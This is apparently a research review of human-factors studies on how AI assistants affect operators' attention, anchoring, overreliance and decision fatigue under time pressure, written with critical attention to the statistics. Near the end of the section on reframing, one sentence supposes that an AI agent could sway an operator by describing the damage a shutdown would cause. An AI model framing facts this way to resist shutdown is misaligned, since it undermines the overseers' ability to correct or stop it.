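The pilots made about 55% more errors with this system than with a paper checklist and a simple error alarm. They made about as many errors when the system chose the form of guidance at random, so tailoring the guidance to brain readings did not visibly reduce errors. Pilots finished faster with the adaptive system, according to the paper's abstract and conclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

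The brain readings suggested that the pilots' working memory was in the desirable range more often with the adaptive guidance, and in interviews the pilots mostly praised it. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent because they had instructions to follow, and so checked less carefully. If so, the assistant harmed performance by reducing the attention pilots gave to the checklist, rather than by overloading them. The study had eight pilots and no deadline, so this explanation is no more than plausible, but it is a reason to distrust any evaluation that measures only how comfortable the operator feels.

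NASA's assistant did much better. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In some runs one drone's battery began to drain too fast, and in others worsening weather affected all four drones. The assistant posted changes in a risk score to a chat window and recommended an action once the risk reached a set level. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. The messages were scripted, not generated by a language model.

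The pilots' actions differed more with and without the assistant than the abstract suggests, since it reports no significant differences in performance, workload, awareness of the situation or trust. All ten pilots acted on both problems when they had the assistant, but without it only two acted on the failing battery and five on the weather. Each pilot faced both problems with and without help, so eight dealt with the battery only with the assistant and none only without it. By a rough calculation, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The weather split, five to none, is weaker evidence. The five pilots who acted on the weather without help took 67 seconds on average, compared with 34 for all ten with the assistant.

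The comparison favoured the assistant, because its scripted recommendations were always right and the pilots without it got no alert at all. A plain battery alarm might have done as well. Still, the result shows how an assistant can save more attention than it takes. The assistant watched the batteries and the weather, which most pilots were failing to do, and interrupted the pilots when something changed. In the tactical simulation, by contrast, participants could already see the threats on the map, and the assistant gave them another window to watch.

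### A chat window instead of a dashboard

An operator without an assistant usually has to search for information, which also takes attention. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared searching a dashboard with asking a chatbot in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*. Twenty people, mostly computer science students, answered questions about a simulated factory using either a commercial dashboard or a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4o. Two tasks required finding a fact, and the other two required a decision, such as which cutting machine would save the most money if it powered down automatically when idle. Each person did two tasks with each interface, so ten people used each interface on any given task.

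Participants were about 41% faster with the chatbot in one fact-finding task and 46% faster in one decision task. In the other two tasks they were slightly faster on average with the dashboard, but those differences could be due to chance. Their answers were reliably more accurate with the chatbot in one task, and they reported reliably less mental effort with it in one task. The results are encouraging for chat, but the sample is too small to show that the interfaces performed equally well where no reliable difference was found.

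In interviews, participants attributed the savings to having fewer steps to do themselves. With the dashboard, they had to find the right view, remember a number, open another view and compare. The chatbot could do all of that in answer to one question. For an engineer whose working memory is already full, having less to remember could matter more than the seconds saved.

Participants used some of the effort the chatbot saved them to check its answers. Those who doubted an answer asked again to see whether it changed, or challenged the chatbot and lost confidence when it backed down. Of the 18 participants who chose a single interface for when speed mattered, 15 chose the chatbot. For confidence in the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone. An outage calls for both speed and confidence, which may be why some participants wanted the two interfaces side by side.

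None of the tasks had a deadline, and the factory's data didn't change while people worked. The experiment therefore couldn't test a dashboard's main advantage in an emergency, which is that it shows changes nobody thought to ask about.

### What might explain the pattern

These studies differ in so many ways at once that no single factor can account for their results. Four differences seem likely to matter.

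One is whether the assistant uses text or speech. Text competes with anything else the operator needs to see, which is probably why it cut the time spent watching the simulation so sharply. Speech leaves the eyes free but still takes attention, as the missed buzzes show. It would therefore suit an operator whose work is mostly visual much better than an engineer on a conference call with six colleagues. No study here gave people the same assistant in both forms, and the figures can't show which form takes more attention, because a fifth of a person's viewing time and a 15-point rise in missed buzzes are not on the same scale.

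Who starts the exchange probably matters as well. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), Bond, Choe and colleagues put 40 drivers in a simulator with a ChatGPT voice assistant. The assistant greeted the driver and made a sympathetic remark after each of four hazards, such as a dog running into the road. Otherwise it stayed silent until the driver said its name. Drivers drove more steadily with it than with no assistant or with one that made only the scripted remarks. Compared with no assistant, their lane position varied about 16% less and their acceleration about 15% less.

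Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract the drivers. They suggest, but did not test, that drivers saved their questions for easy stretches of road. The conversation may also have kept drivers alert on a dull route, a benefit that an engineer is unlikely to need during an outage. Only about a quarter of the drivers' 251 requests and remarks concerned the drive, and many of the others were requests for trivia, jokes or recommendations. The study did not measure how fast drivers reacted to the hazards or where they looked, so their steadier steering does not prove that they drove more safely.

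Freedom to choose the moment could also explain the results of the tactical simulation, where text appeared whenever the event log changed. The log changes most often when the operator is busiest, so an assistant that comments on every change will tend to interrupt at the worst time. But the NASA assistant also started exchanges itself, and the pilots still benefited. An unrequested message seems to be worth the interruption when it reports something the operator has missed, and much less so when it comments on something already on the screen.

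Longer exchanges take more attention in total, even if they don't become more tiring. Monk and colleagues found that drivers' miss rates stayed level through conversations of up to 14 turns or six minutes. At that rate, with a buzz about every four seconds, a driver would miss one or two extra buzzes during a 35-second question and about four during a two-minute conversation. None of the studies varied the length of an assistant's replies alone, so the effect of cutting a 300-word answer to 50 words can only be estimated from reading speed.

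The last difference is how busy the operator is. In the tactical simulation, the number of threats nearly tripled between the low-demand and high-demand runs, and participants' average rating of the assistant's trustworthiness fell from 70 to 52.5 out of 100. But the time they spent looking at it fell only from 109 to 92 seconds, which could be chance. When threats came one at a time, spending ninety seconds away from the map did almost no harm, because a threat would still be there when they looked back. With several threats active at once, spending that long away may have kept them from ever reaching one of the threats.

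The on-road study used quiet roads, the driving simulator had four hazards in about 15 minutes, and the checklist and factory tasks had no time limit. An assistant's demands on attention are easiest to absorb under these conditions. The experiment with the most crowded schedule found the clearest loss, but it had ten participants and a badly designed text window, and nobody has yet repeated it with experienced operators and a current model. None of these experiments measured how long people took to resume their task after a message, or tested what happens when an operator under pressure follows wrong advice.

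## How does AI advice change a decision made under time pressure?

An AI assistant that correctly identifies why a payment service is failing may help an engineer fix it with minutes to spare, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer has little time to find out.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer seen, even when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Anchoring can cause overreliance, and so can misplaced trust or not knowing enough to spot the mistake. Anchoring can also lead people to ignore good advice, because someone who has already reached an answer may stick to it.

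### Why a deadline strengthens anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach something plausible, which is often too soon. A deadline makes them stop even sooner. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. For example, an engineer with ten minutes to decide should not spend most of them questioning an AI's suggestion that is probably right.

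Rastogi and colleagues also give a formula for anchoring. For a choice between two causes, A and B, it comes to:

*Odds of A over B = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ*

Each ratio measures how strongly the evidence, the AI's advice, or the person's prior belief favours A over B. All three exponents equal 1 if the person weighs everything correctly, and β is above 1 if they are anchored on the AI's advice.

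Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer starts out thinking the database and the network are equally likely to be at fault. The graphs favour the network by three to one. The assistant blames the database, and it is right twice as often as it is wrong. The correct odds for the database are 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, a probability of 40%, so the engineer should check the network first. If the engineer gives the assistant's advice twice its proper weight (β = 2), the odds become 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, a probability of 57%, and the engineer restarts the database. A deadline could lead to the same choice without making the engineer trust the AI any more. An engineer who only glances at the graphs might give them half their proper weight (α = 0.5), which raises the probability for the database to 54%.

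To test whether more time weakens anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students had passed a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, together with an AI's prediction. In the practice cases the AI was 85% accurate, and the researchers told the workers so. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, chosen so that workers would have a fair chance of noticing the errors. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case.

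Workers rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The gain is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 27 percentage points. On the other 28 cases, workers rejected about a tenth of the predictions however long they had, although a quarter of those predictions were wrong. More time seems to help people reject bad advice only when they know enough to do better.

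The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't show how much of the effect was anchoring. Ten seconds is not long to read and think about ten facts, and a worker who hasn't finished has good reason to accept the AI's prediction.

### Advice before or after a first answer

A deadline can make people rely on an AI less, rather than more, if they answer before seeing its recommendation. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), people saw the AI's recommendation only after giving their own answer. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider, according to a summary in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). They had apparently anchored on their own answers. Giving them less time to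 study the problem beforehand had no consistent effect.

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders directly. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own logical rules, and participants had to work out which of several medicines the rules allowed. Sometimes two medicines were correct but one treated more symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, the other correct one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a one-line reason. Anyone who always followed it would score 0.70 on average. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

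Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. Another group had no AI, and another got a random mix. The time pressure came from a 60-second timer that counted down on each puzzle and turned red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had already worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new people, each of whom worked for 20 minutes either with or without the timer.

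| Second experiment | Score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

This time the timer clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice before answering. With the timer running, they were also 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who answered before seeing it, and their scores were not reliably lower. Without the timer, the order made no reliable difference to speed, score or overreliance.

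The AI also helped most under time pressure. It raised scores by 0.11 without the timer and 0.23 with it, mainly because people working alone did much worse when they hurried. Overreliance did limited damage because the AI recommended something other than the best medicine in only 40% of puzzles. An 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance on those puzzles adds about seven poor choices per hundred puzzles overall, and some of those choices still earned half marks.

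Whether the faster order is better depends on the work. At these speeds, a person gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes when the advice comes first and 22 when they answer first, which is a large gain for someone with a long queue of small decisions. But an engineer about to restart a production database is making one decision, and saving 14 seconds matters little if the restart is a mistake. We can't estimate how often such a mistake would happen from this experiment, because its participants were laypeople with every relevant fact on the screen.

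Participants who overrelied on the AI more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten. Under time pressure, the half that overrelied less outscored both the AI and the people working alone, while the other half did not reliably beat the AI. The gap between the halves is partly true by definition, because overrelying means getting puzzles wrong, but it remained when Swaroop and colleagues grouped people by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes and scored them on the rest. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would overrely.

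Experiments with firmer time limits have had mixed results. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier ones. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. They performed worse with less time, with or without a decision aid, and agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In a study by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

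Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone pilots deciding whether to attack. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and the paper reports no effect of either the time limit or the advice on how often they attacked. The attack rate could miss an effect of the advice, though, because it would stay level if some advice encouraged attacks and other advice discouraged them. The paper does not report how often participants followed bad advice. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with AI advice (69 compared with 75, on a scale from −100 to 100).

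### Trauma decisions against a countdown

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians, including surgeons and emergency physicians, from six American health systems. Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on real children with serious injuries. In each case, a voice recording of about 90 seconds gave the paramedics' report and then the examination findings. The clinicians had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or any of several other treatments. The researchers scored only the transfusion and brain surgery decisions.

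In three cases, the clinicians had no AI. In three others, a screen listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display ended with one recommendation about transfusion and one about surgery. The researchers scripted the display rather than using a real AI, and they made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Clinicians decided correctly about 56% of the time without the AI and about two-thirds of the time with its summary and recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 2.7. The summary alone brought a smaller improvement that could be due to chance. The difference between the summary alone and the summary with recommendations could also be due to chance, so the data do not show that the recommendations added anything. Neither kind of support measurably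 lengthened decisions. Clinicians ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, so the time pressure was not severe.

The recommendations may also have helped less than the overall result suggests. They appeared only when the recording ended, and the two AI displays looked the same until then. But among the answers that clinicians settled on before that point and never changed, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in the cases with only a summary. Part of this gap arises because wrong answers that clinicians later corrected were not counted in this early group. However, clinicians corrected only 16 answers after a recommendation appeared, which is probably too few to explain the whole gap, and the rest may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of support did no harm, but weaker evidence about which part of it helped.

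The clinicians seem to have anchored on their own first answers. In about half of all decisions, they chose an answer before hearing any examination findings. In 66 decisions, they had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared, and they changed 15 of those answers. Incorrect recommendations had even less influence, and clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice after one appeared. In about a third of decisions, the clinician had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

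Advice is hard to time in an emergency. Early advice can stop a medical team from preparing the wrong treatment, but the AI has to base it on very little information. If the AI waits for more information, its advice will be more accurate, but the team may already have acted. The same problem occurs in an outage, because the logs that would identify the cause often arrive after the engineer has picked a theory.

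### When bad advice does more harm than good advice helps

Wrong recommendations had much more influence in an experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They showed ten past intensive-care cases to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how worried they were about each patient. Depending on the experimental condition, participants saw no AI output, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

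Participants were scored on how well their worry separated patients who had emergencies from those who did not. Compared with working without AI, they scored 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss would mean that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger loss would mean that they worried more about the patients without emergencies.

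Participants followed the AI's prediction, which the screen displayed as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it, so the notes did little to protect them. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the bar "swept everything else away". This suggests that people may not catch a bad recommendation even when they can see the evidence next to it.

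These percentages compare the AI at its best with the AI at its worst. Whether it did more good than harm overall also depends on how often its predictions were misleading. At the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108% would cancel out if about 36% of predictions were misleading. Below that rate, the AI would help on average, although a hospital might reasonably care more about one missed emergency than about several slightly better ratings.

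The imbalance may be partly due to the cases, because the algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants assessed easily on their own. A good prediction could do little to improve the assessments of those patients, but a bad one could make them much worse.

Engineers have begun to make the same claim about outages. In *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool* (Salter, 2026), the incident-response specialist Beth Adele Long says that bad AI predictions worsen performance much more than good ones improve it. She attributes the point to a conference talk and names no study. The nurse experiment supports the claim for one algorithm and one kind of judgement, but the published accounts mention no deadline, and nobody has shown that the same imbalance holds for engineers diagnosing a fault.

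The trauma clinicians may have resisted bad advice because most were experienced, or because they had usually reached an answer before the advice appeared. The nursing students were mostly undergraduates, and the prediction was on the screen while they were forming a view. Either difference could explain the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to determine which matters more.

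### Trying harder, and hearing better arguments

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that people were less careful with AI advice when a mistake would be more serious, though he had expected the opposite. In his experiment, 52 people looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, and later judged the same pictures with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at risk. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, though everyone received £4.50 in the end.

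The high-stakes group took longer over each picture when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate and overrelied on the AI more. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. High stakes weakened that link and may have reversed it. Johnson suggests that people under pressure became less sure of their own judgement and deferred to the AI, perhaps partly to share the responsibility. Salatino's drone pilots felt less responsible, which would fit that explanation but does not confirm it.

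This does not necessarily contradict Rastogi and colleagues' finding that more time weakens anchoring, because they assigned the time at random, whereas Johnson's participants had no deadline and chose how long to take. People often take longest when they are least sure, so a slow decision may reflect doubt rather than careful checking. An operator given two more minutes might use them to test the AI's suggestion, or might spend them worrying and then accept it.

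Explanations are another common remedy, and language models can write fluent ones for any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether these explanations improve decisions. The study asked 320 people to predict students' results or strangers' incomes with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some people saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

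No style of explanation made people reliably more accurate. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and mildly persuasive ones may have done so too. Extremely persuasive explanations did not reliably have this effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Further analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

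The explanations also took time. They appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only when the text was complete. The researchers started timing at that point, so their figures leave out the wait. Even so, people took longer to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation than after a prediction alone. For the engineer with ten minutes, a paragraph on why the database is at fault could therefore take time to read and then think about without making the diagnosis more accurate.

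The experiment had no deadline, and participants could not question the model. An engineer can ask an assistant what evidence would prove it wrong, which might help more than a longer argument for the same answer. None of these experiments tested that kind of questioning under time pressure.

### When the AI changes the question

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the question in advance, such as pass or fail, or whether to transfuse. In an emergency, an operator often has to work out what the question is. An assistant can influence how the operator does this by reframing the problem, even if everything it says is true.

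Suppose the assistant summarises the first five minutes of the payment failure. It lists the rising error rate and the slow database queries, but leaves out a routine change to the network settings 20 minutes earlier. The engineer now has to choose between restarting the database and adding capacity to it. Both may be sensible responses to a database fault, but the engineer is no longer considering whether the database is at fault.

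Some of the trauma clinicians saw this risk in the summaries they used. Participants generally worried less about summaries than about recommendations, and one expected summaries to be "pretty objective". But another warned that a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". In Salter's article, John Allspaw, a colleague of Long's, raises a similar problem with the timelines that AI tools build for post-incident reviews. Every timeline reflects a choice about which events matter, and he asks how the AI decides which ones to dismiss. During an outage that choice matters more, because the engineer may act on the timeline within minutes.

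AI advice can also lead people to settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines in their puzzles partly for this reason. A participant could confirm that the recommended medicine satisfied the rules, which takes less time than finding the best one, and never check whether another medicine treated more symptoms. An engineer does the same when they ask an assistant for a fix and check only that the command is safe to run.

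The order of a list could have a similar effect. If an assistant gives four possible causes and the engineer has time to test only one, the engineer is more likely to test the first, even if the assistant listed them in no particular order. This follows from how anchoring works, but none of these experiments varied the order of the options, so the size of the effect under a deadline is unknown.

The operator can also start the reframing. An engineer who types "is the database causing this?" has already narrowed the question, and if the assistant agrees, the engineer may treat a guess as a conclusion. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI support in pathology, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where inaccurate AI output reinforces a person's own mistake. The study raises the possibility that time pressure makes this worse. Showing the advice only after the person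 has given a first answer would not prevent the error, because the AI agrees with that answer.

Any of these framings is harder to escape when it comes with a confident story. Long remarks that engineers know which colleagues to believe from working with them, and that AI usually belongs with the colleagues who are "often wrong, never in doubt". How the stakes are described may also matter. Johnson's participants overrelied more when the disease was described as life-threatening, but the bonus changed too, so the wording alone may not explain the difference. An AI agent could influence an operator in the same way by describing the damage a shutdown would cause, even if every detail were accurate.

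Sometimes the new question is better than the old one, as when the engineer is fixated on the database and the assistant mentions the network change. Several trauma clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and reconsider, and one found this useful even when the AI might be wrong. But an operator can check a claim in a summary much more easily than detect an omission. To find what the assistant left out, the engineer has to read the raw logs, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

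## Do people decide worse after many decisions?

An AI assistant gives an engineer more decisions to make as well as more to read. The engineer has to judge whether to follow its suggestion, whether to answer its closing question and, if it is an agent, whether to let it run a command. Each choice takes a few seconds. Many people believe that each decision also leaves a person a little less able to make the next one well, but the evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests, and almost none of it involves AI. If the belief is correct, fifty small requests in the afternoon could spoil an important decision in the evening.

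### How decision fatigue differs from tiredness

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to put less effort into decisions as the burden of earlier ones builds up. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older definition that describes it as an impaired ability to decide. The difference matters because a decision can take less effort without being worse. For example, a tired engineer who follows the standard repair procedure may do better than a rested one who tries something cleverer.

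Poor sleep, boredom and habituation can all look like decision fatigue. Someone who has slept badly may decide carelessly even if they have made no decisions all day. Boredom makes people lose interest in a dull task, even one with few choices. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating, such as a warning that has always turned out to be harmless, and it requires no mental strain. Any of these could lead an operator to approve something carelessly at the end of a shift, but the remedies differ. A break might restore a fatigued operator, whereas someone who has learned to ignore prompts probably needs to see fewer of them.

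### The theory and the parole judges

The idea grew out of ego depletion, a theory developed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues. *Self-Regulatory Capacities Are Depleted in a Domain-Specific Manner* explains that, under this theory, people draw on one limited internal resource when they resist impulses, control their emotions or make difficult choices. Using it on one task would leave less for the next, even if the two are unrelated.

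*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the study that made decision fatigue famous, examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges in parole hearings. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, for roughly six minutes each, and stopped for a snack and for lunch. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session, nearly 0% by the end, and about 65% again after the break. Refusals took less time than favourable rulings (5.2 minutes compared with 7.4) and had shorter written verdicts. Danziger and colleagues therefore suggested that mentally depleted judges chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

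This explanation works only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived and judges did not know the details of the next case. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for this, but they did not report how much of it remained.

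Glöckner also showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce a similar decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will issue mostly refusals in the last few minutes. In one version of the simulation, 12% of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, a judge who took only cases that fit would then approve about 13% of them. The judge would need a rough idea of how long the next case would take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without that estimate, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it came from the way Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their data.

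Large replications of ego depletion itself have found little or no effect. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 51% of the time. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) covered 36 laboratories and found a difference of 0.06, which was also not statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) covered 12 laboratories and found a statistically significant difference, but it was only 0.10.

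These were short laboratory tasks, so they can't show what happens over a full day of work. Decision fatigue could also exist without a limited resource, if people become less willing to exert mental effort the longer they have been doing so.

### Swedish nurses on overlapping shifts

The strongest recent test is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), a search for this unwillingness in records of 231,076 calls that 174 nurses handled for Sweden's national medical advice line. Two of the four researchers had earlier reported decision fatigue in surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last. The new study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers saw the data, so they could not search the results for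 a pattern and then call it fatigue.

For each call, the nurse rated how urgently the patient needed to be seen, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). Andersson and colleagues reasoned that a fatigued nurse would gather less information and rely more on what they already expected. They therefore predicted that fatigued nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, such as chest pain. They also predicted that fatigued nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending a patient to be seen is the safe choice when ruling out something serious would take more questions.

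Andersson and colleagues compared calls that nurses took after clearly different amounts of work, but did not measure how tired the nurses felt. The first comparison used the afternoon overlap between shifts, when nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups answered calls from the same queue, in an order that was close to random. The second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, for nurses who took at least five calls in quick succession on each side of it. These restrictions left at most 9,648 calls for the first comparison and 3,794 for the second, so the main tests used far fewer calls than the headline number.

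| Comparison | Odds of choosing the usual rating | Average urgency, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift vs start of afternoon shift | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.07 higher (0.00 to 0.14 higher) |
| Before a break vs after it | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.06 lower (0.15 lower to 0.03 higher) |

The ranges in brackets show where the true difference probably lies. Around breaks, both estimates went in the opposite direction to what decision fatigue predicts. At the end of the morning shift, both went in the predicted direction but were small. A rise of 0.07 is equivalent to nurses rating seven calls in every hundred one step more urgent.

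Andersson and colleagues concluded that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That figure probably overstates the evidence against fatigue, because the analysis allowed for effects much larger than the rating scale could register, and allowing for such large effects counts against the fatigue hypothesis. In a rough recalculation that expects effects of about the size the study was designed to detect, the urgency result for the overlapping shifts would be close to neutral. The ranges in the table are a better guide. Based on them, fatigue is unlikely to have changed the nurses' ratings by as much as the study was designed to detect (about 0.28 points of urgency, or a 50% increase in the odds of the usual rating), but a small effect is still possible.

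Different patients call at night, when local clinics have closed, so urgency ratings can rise between morning and midnight without decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A researcher who relied on the time of day, as many earlier studies did, could easily have attributed this rise to decision fatigue and reached the opposite conclusion. Comparing nurses who are at work at the same hour removes most of this problem.

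The study has other limits. Software guided the nurses through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept them from taking shortcuts. Andersson and colleagues inferred breaks from gaps between calls, but nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. They also had no record of whether a rating was correct. If tired nurses had made more mistakes, rating urgency both too high and too low, the average would have stayed the same.

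### Why the other studies don't settle it

*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), an earlier study of a similar service, covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's medical helpline. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see someone the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. The odds rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. For example, if nurses referred half of callers right after a break, they would refer about 60% just before the next one.

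That is a large change, though not obviously harmful, because a same-day appointment is the safest choice for the patient and mainly costs the health service money. The Scottish study was observational, and the Swedish comparison around breaks, which followed a stricter plan, found nothing similar. However, the number of calls or hours since the start of the shift had no significant effect on referrals in Scotland, which is consistent with the small differences between the Swedish shifts.

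Maier and colleagues gathered 82 studies of decision fatigue in health workers, 72 of them quantitative, and found a significant effect in 45% of the tests. We can't tell from this percentage whether the effect is real, because very different situations could produce it. Suppose 100 teams test an effect that does not exist. About five will get a significant result by chance. If all five publish, but only six of the other 95 do, then 45% of the published tests will be significant. Or suppose the effect is real, but the studies are so small that each has only a 45% chance of detecting it. If every team publishes, about 45% of the tests will again be significant. The same percentage could also arise if the effect occurs in some kinds of work and not in others.

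The count also gives a small study as much weight as a large one and leaves out the size of the effects. The tests also differ in what they count as fatigue. Andersson and colleagues note that the apparent evidence includes doctors prescribing more opioids later in the day and fewer painkillers on night shifts. If either an increase or a decrease counts as fatigue, researchers have two chances to find it. Maier and colleagues themselves criticise the inconsistent definitions and measures.

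Some of the positive results are harder to dismiss. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* reports the effect in bank credit officers whose cases came from an automatic queue, so the officers could not have arranged them in a convenient order, which the parole boards may have done.

Kruer and colleagues tested whether decisions get worse over days of work, rather than hours. They followed 43 hospital doctors for two months and counted days with a warning sign of poor decisions, such as a patient receiving two drugs that work against each other. The number of consecutive days a doctor had worked made no detectable difference. Each extra patient per day raised the odds of a warning sign by about 11%, but most of that increase could arise simply because more patients mean more chances for something to go wrong. By a rough calculation, that alone would raise the odds by about 9% per patient.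 The result is therefore only weak evidence that the amount of work at one time might matter more than the amount already done.

### Workers who feel drained by AI

The main evidence about AI comes from a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI too much. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. The figure was 18% in software development, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little.

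Workers with "brain fry" also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to The Jerusalem Post, but nobody checked these reports against any record of the work. Bedard and colleagues write that brain fry can increase errors, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show this. A heavy workload may cause the AI use, the exhaustion and the mistakes. People who feel foggy may also notice or remember more of their mistakes.

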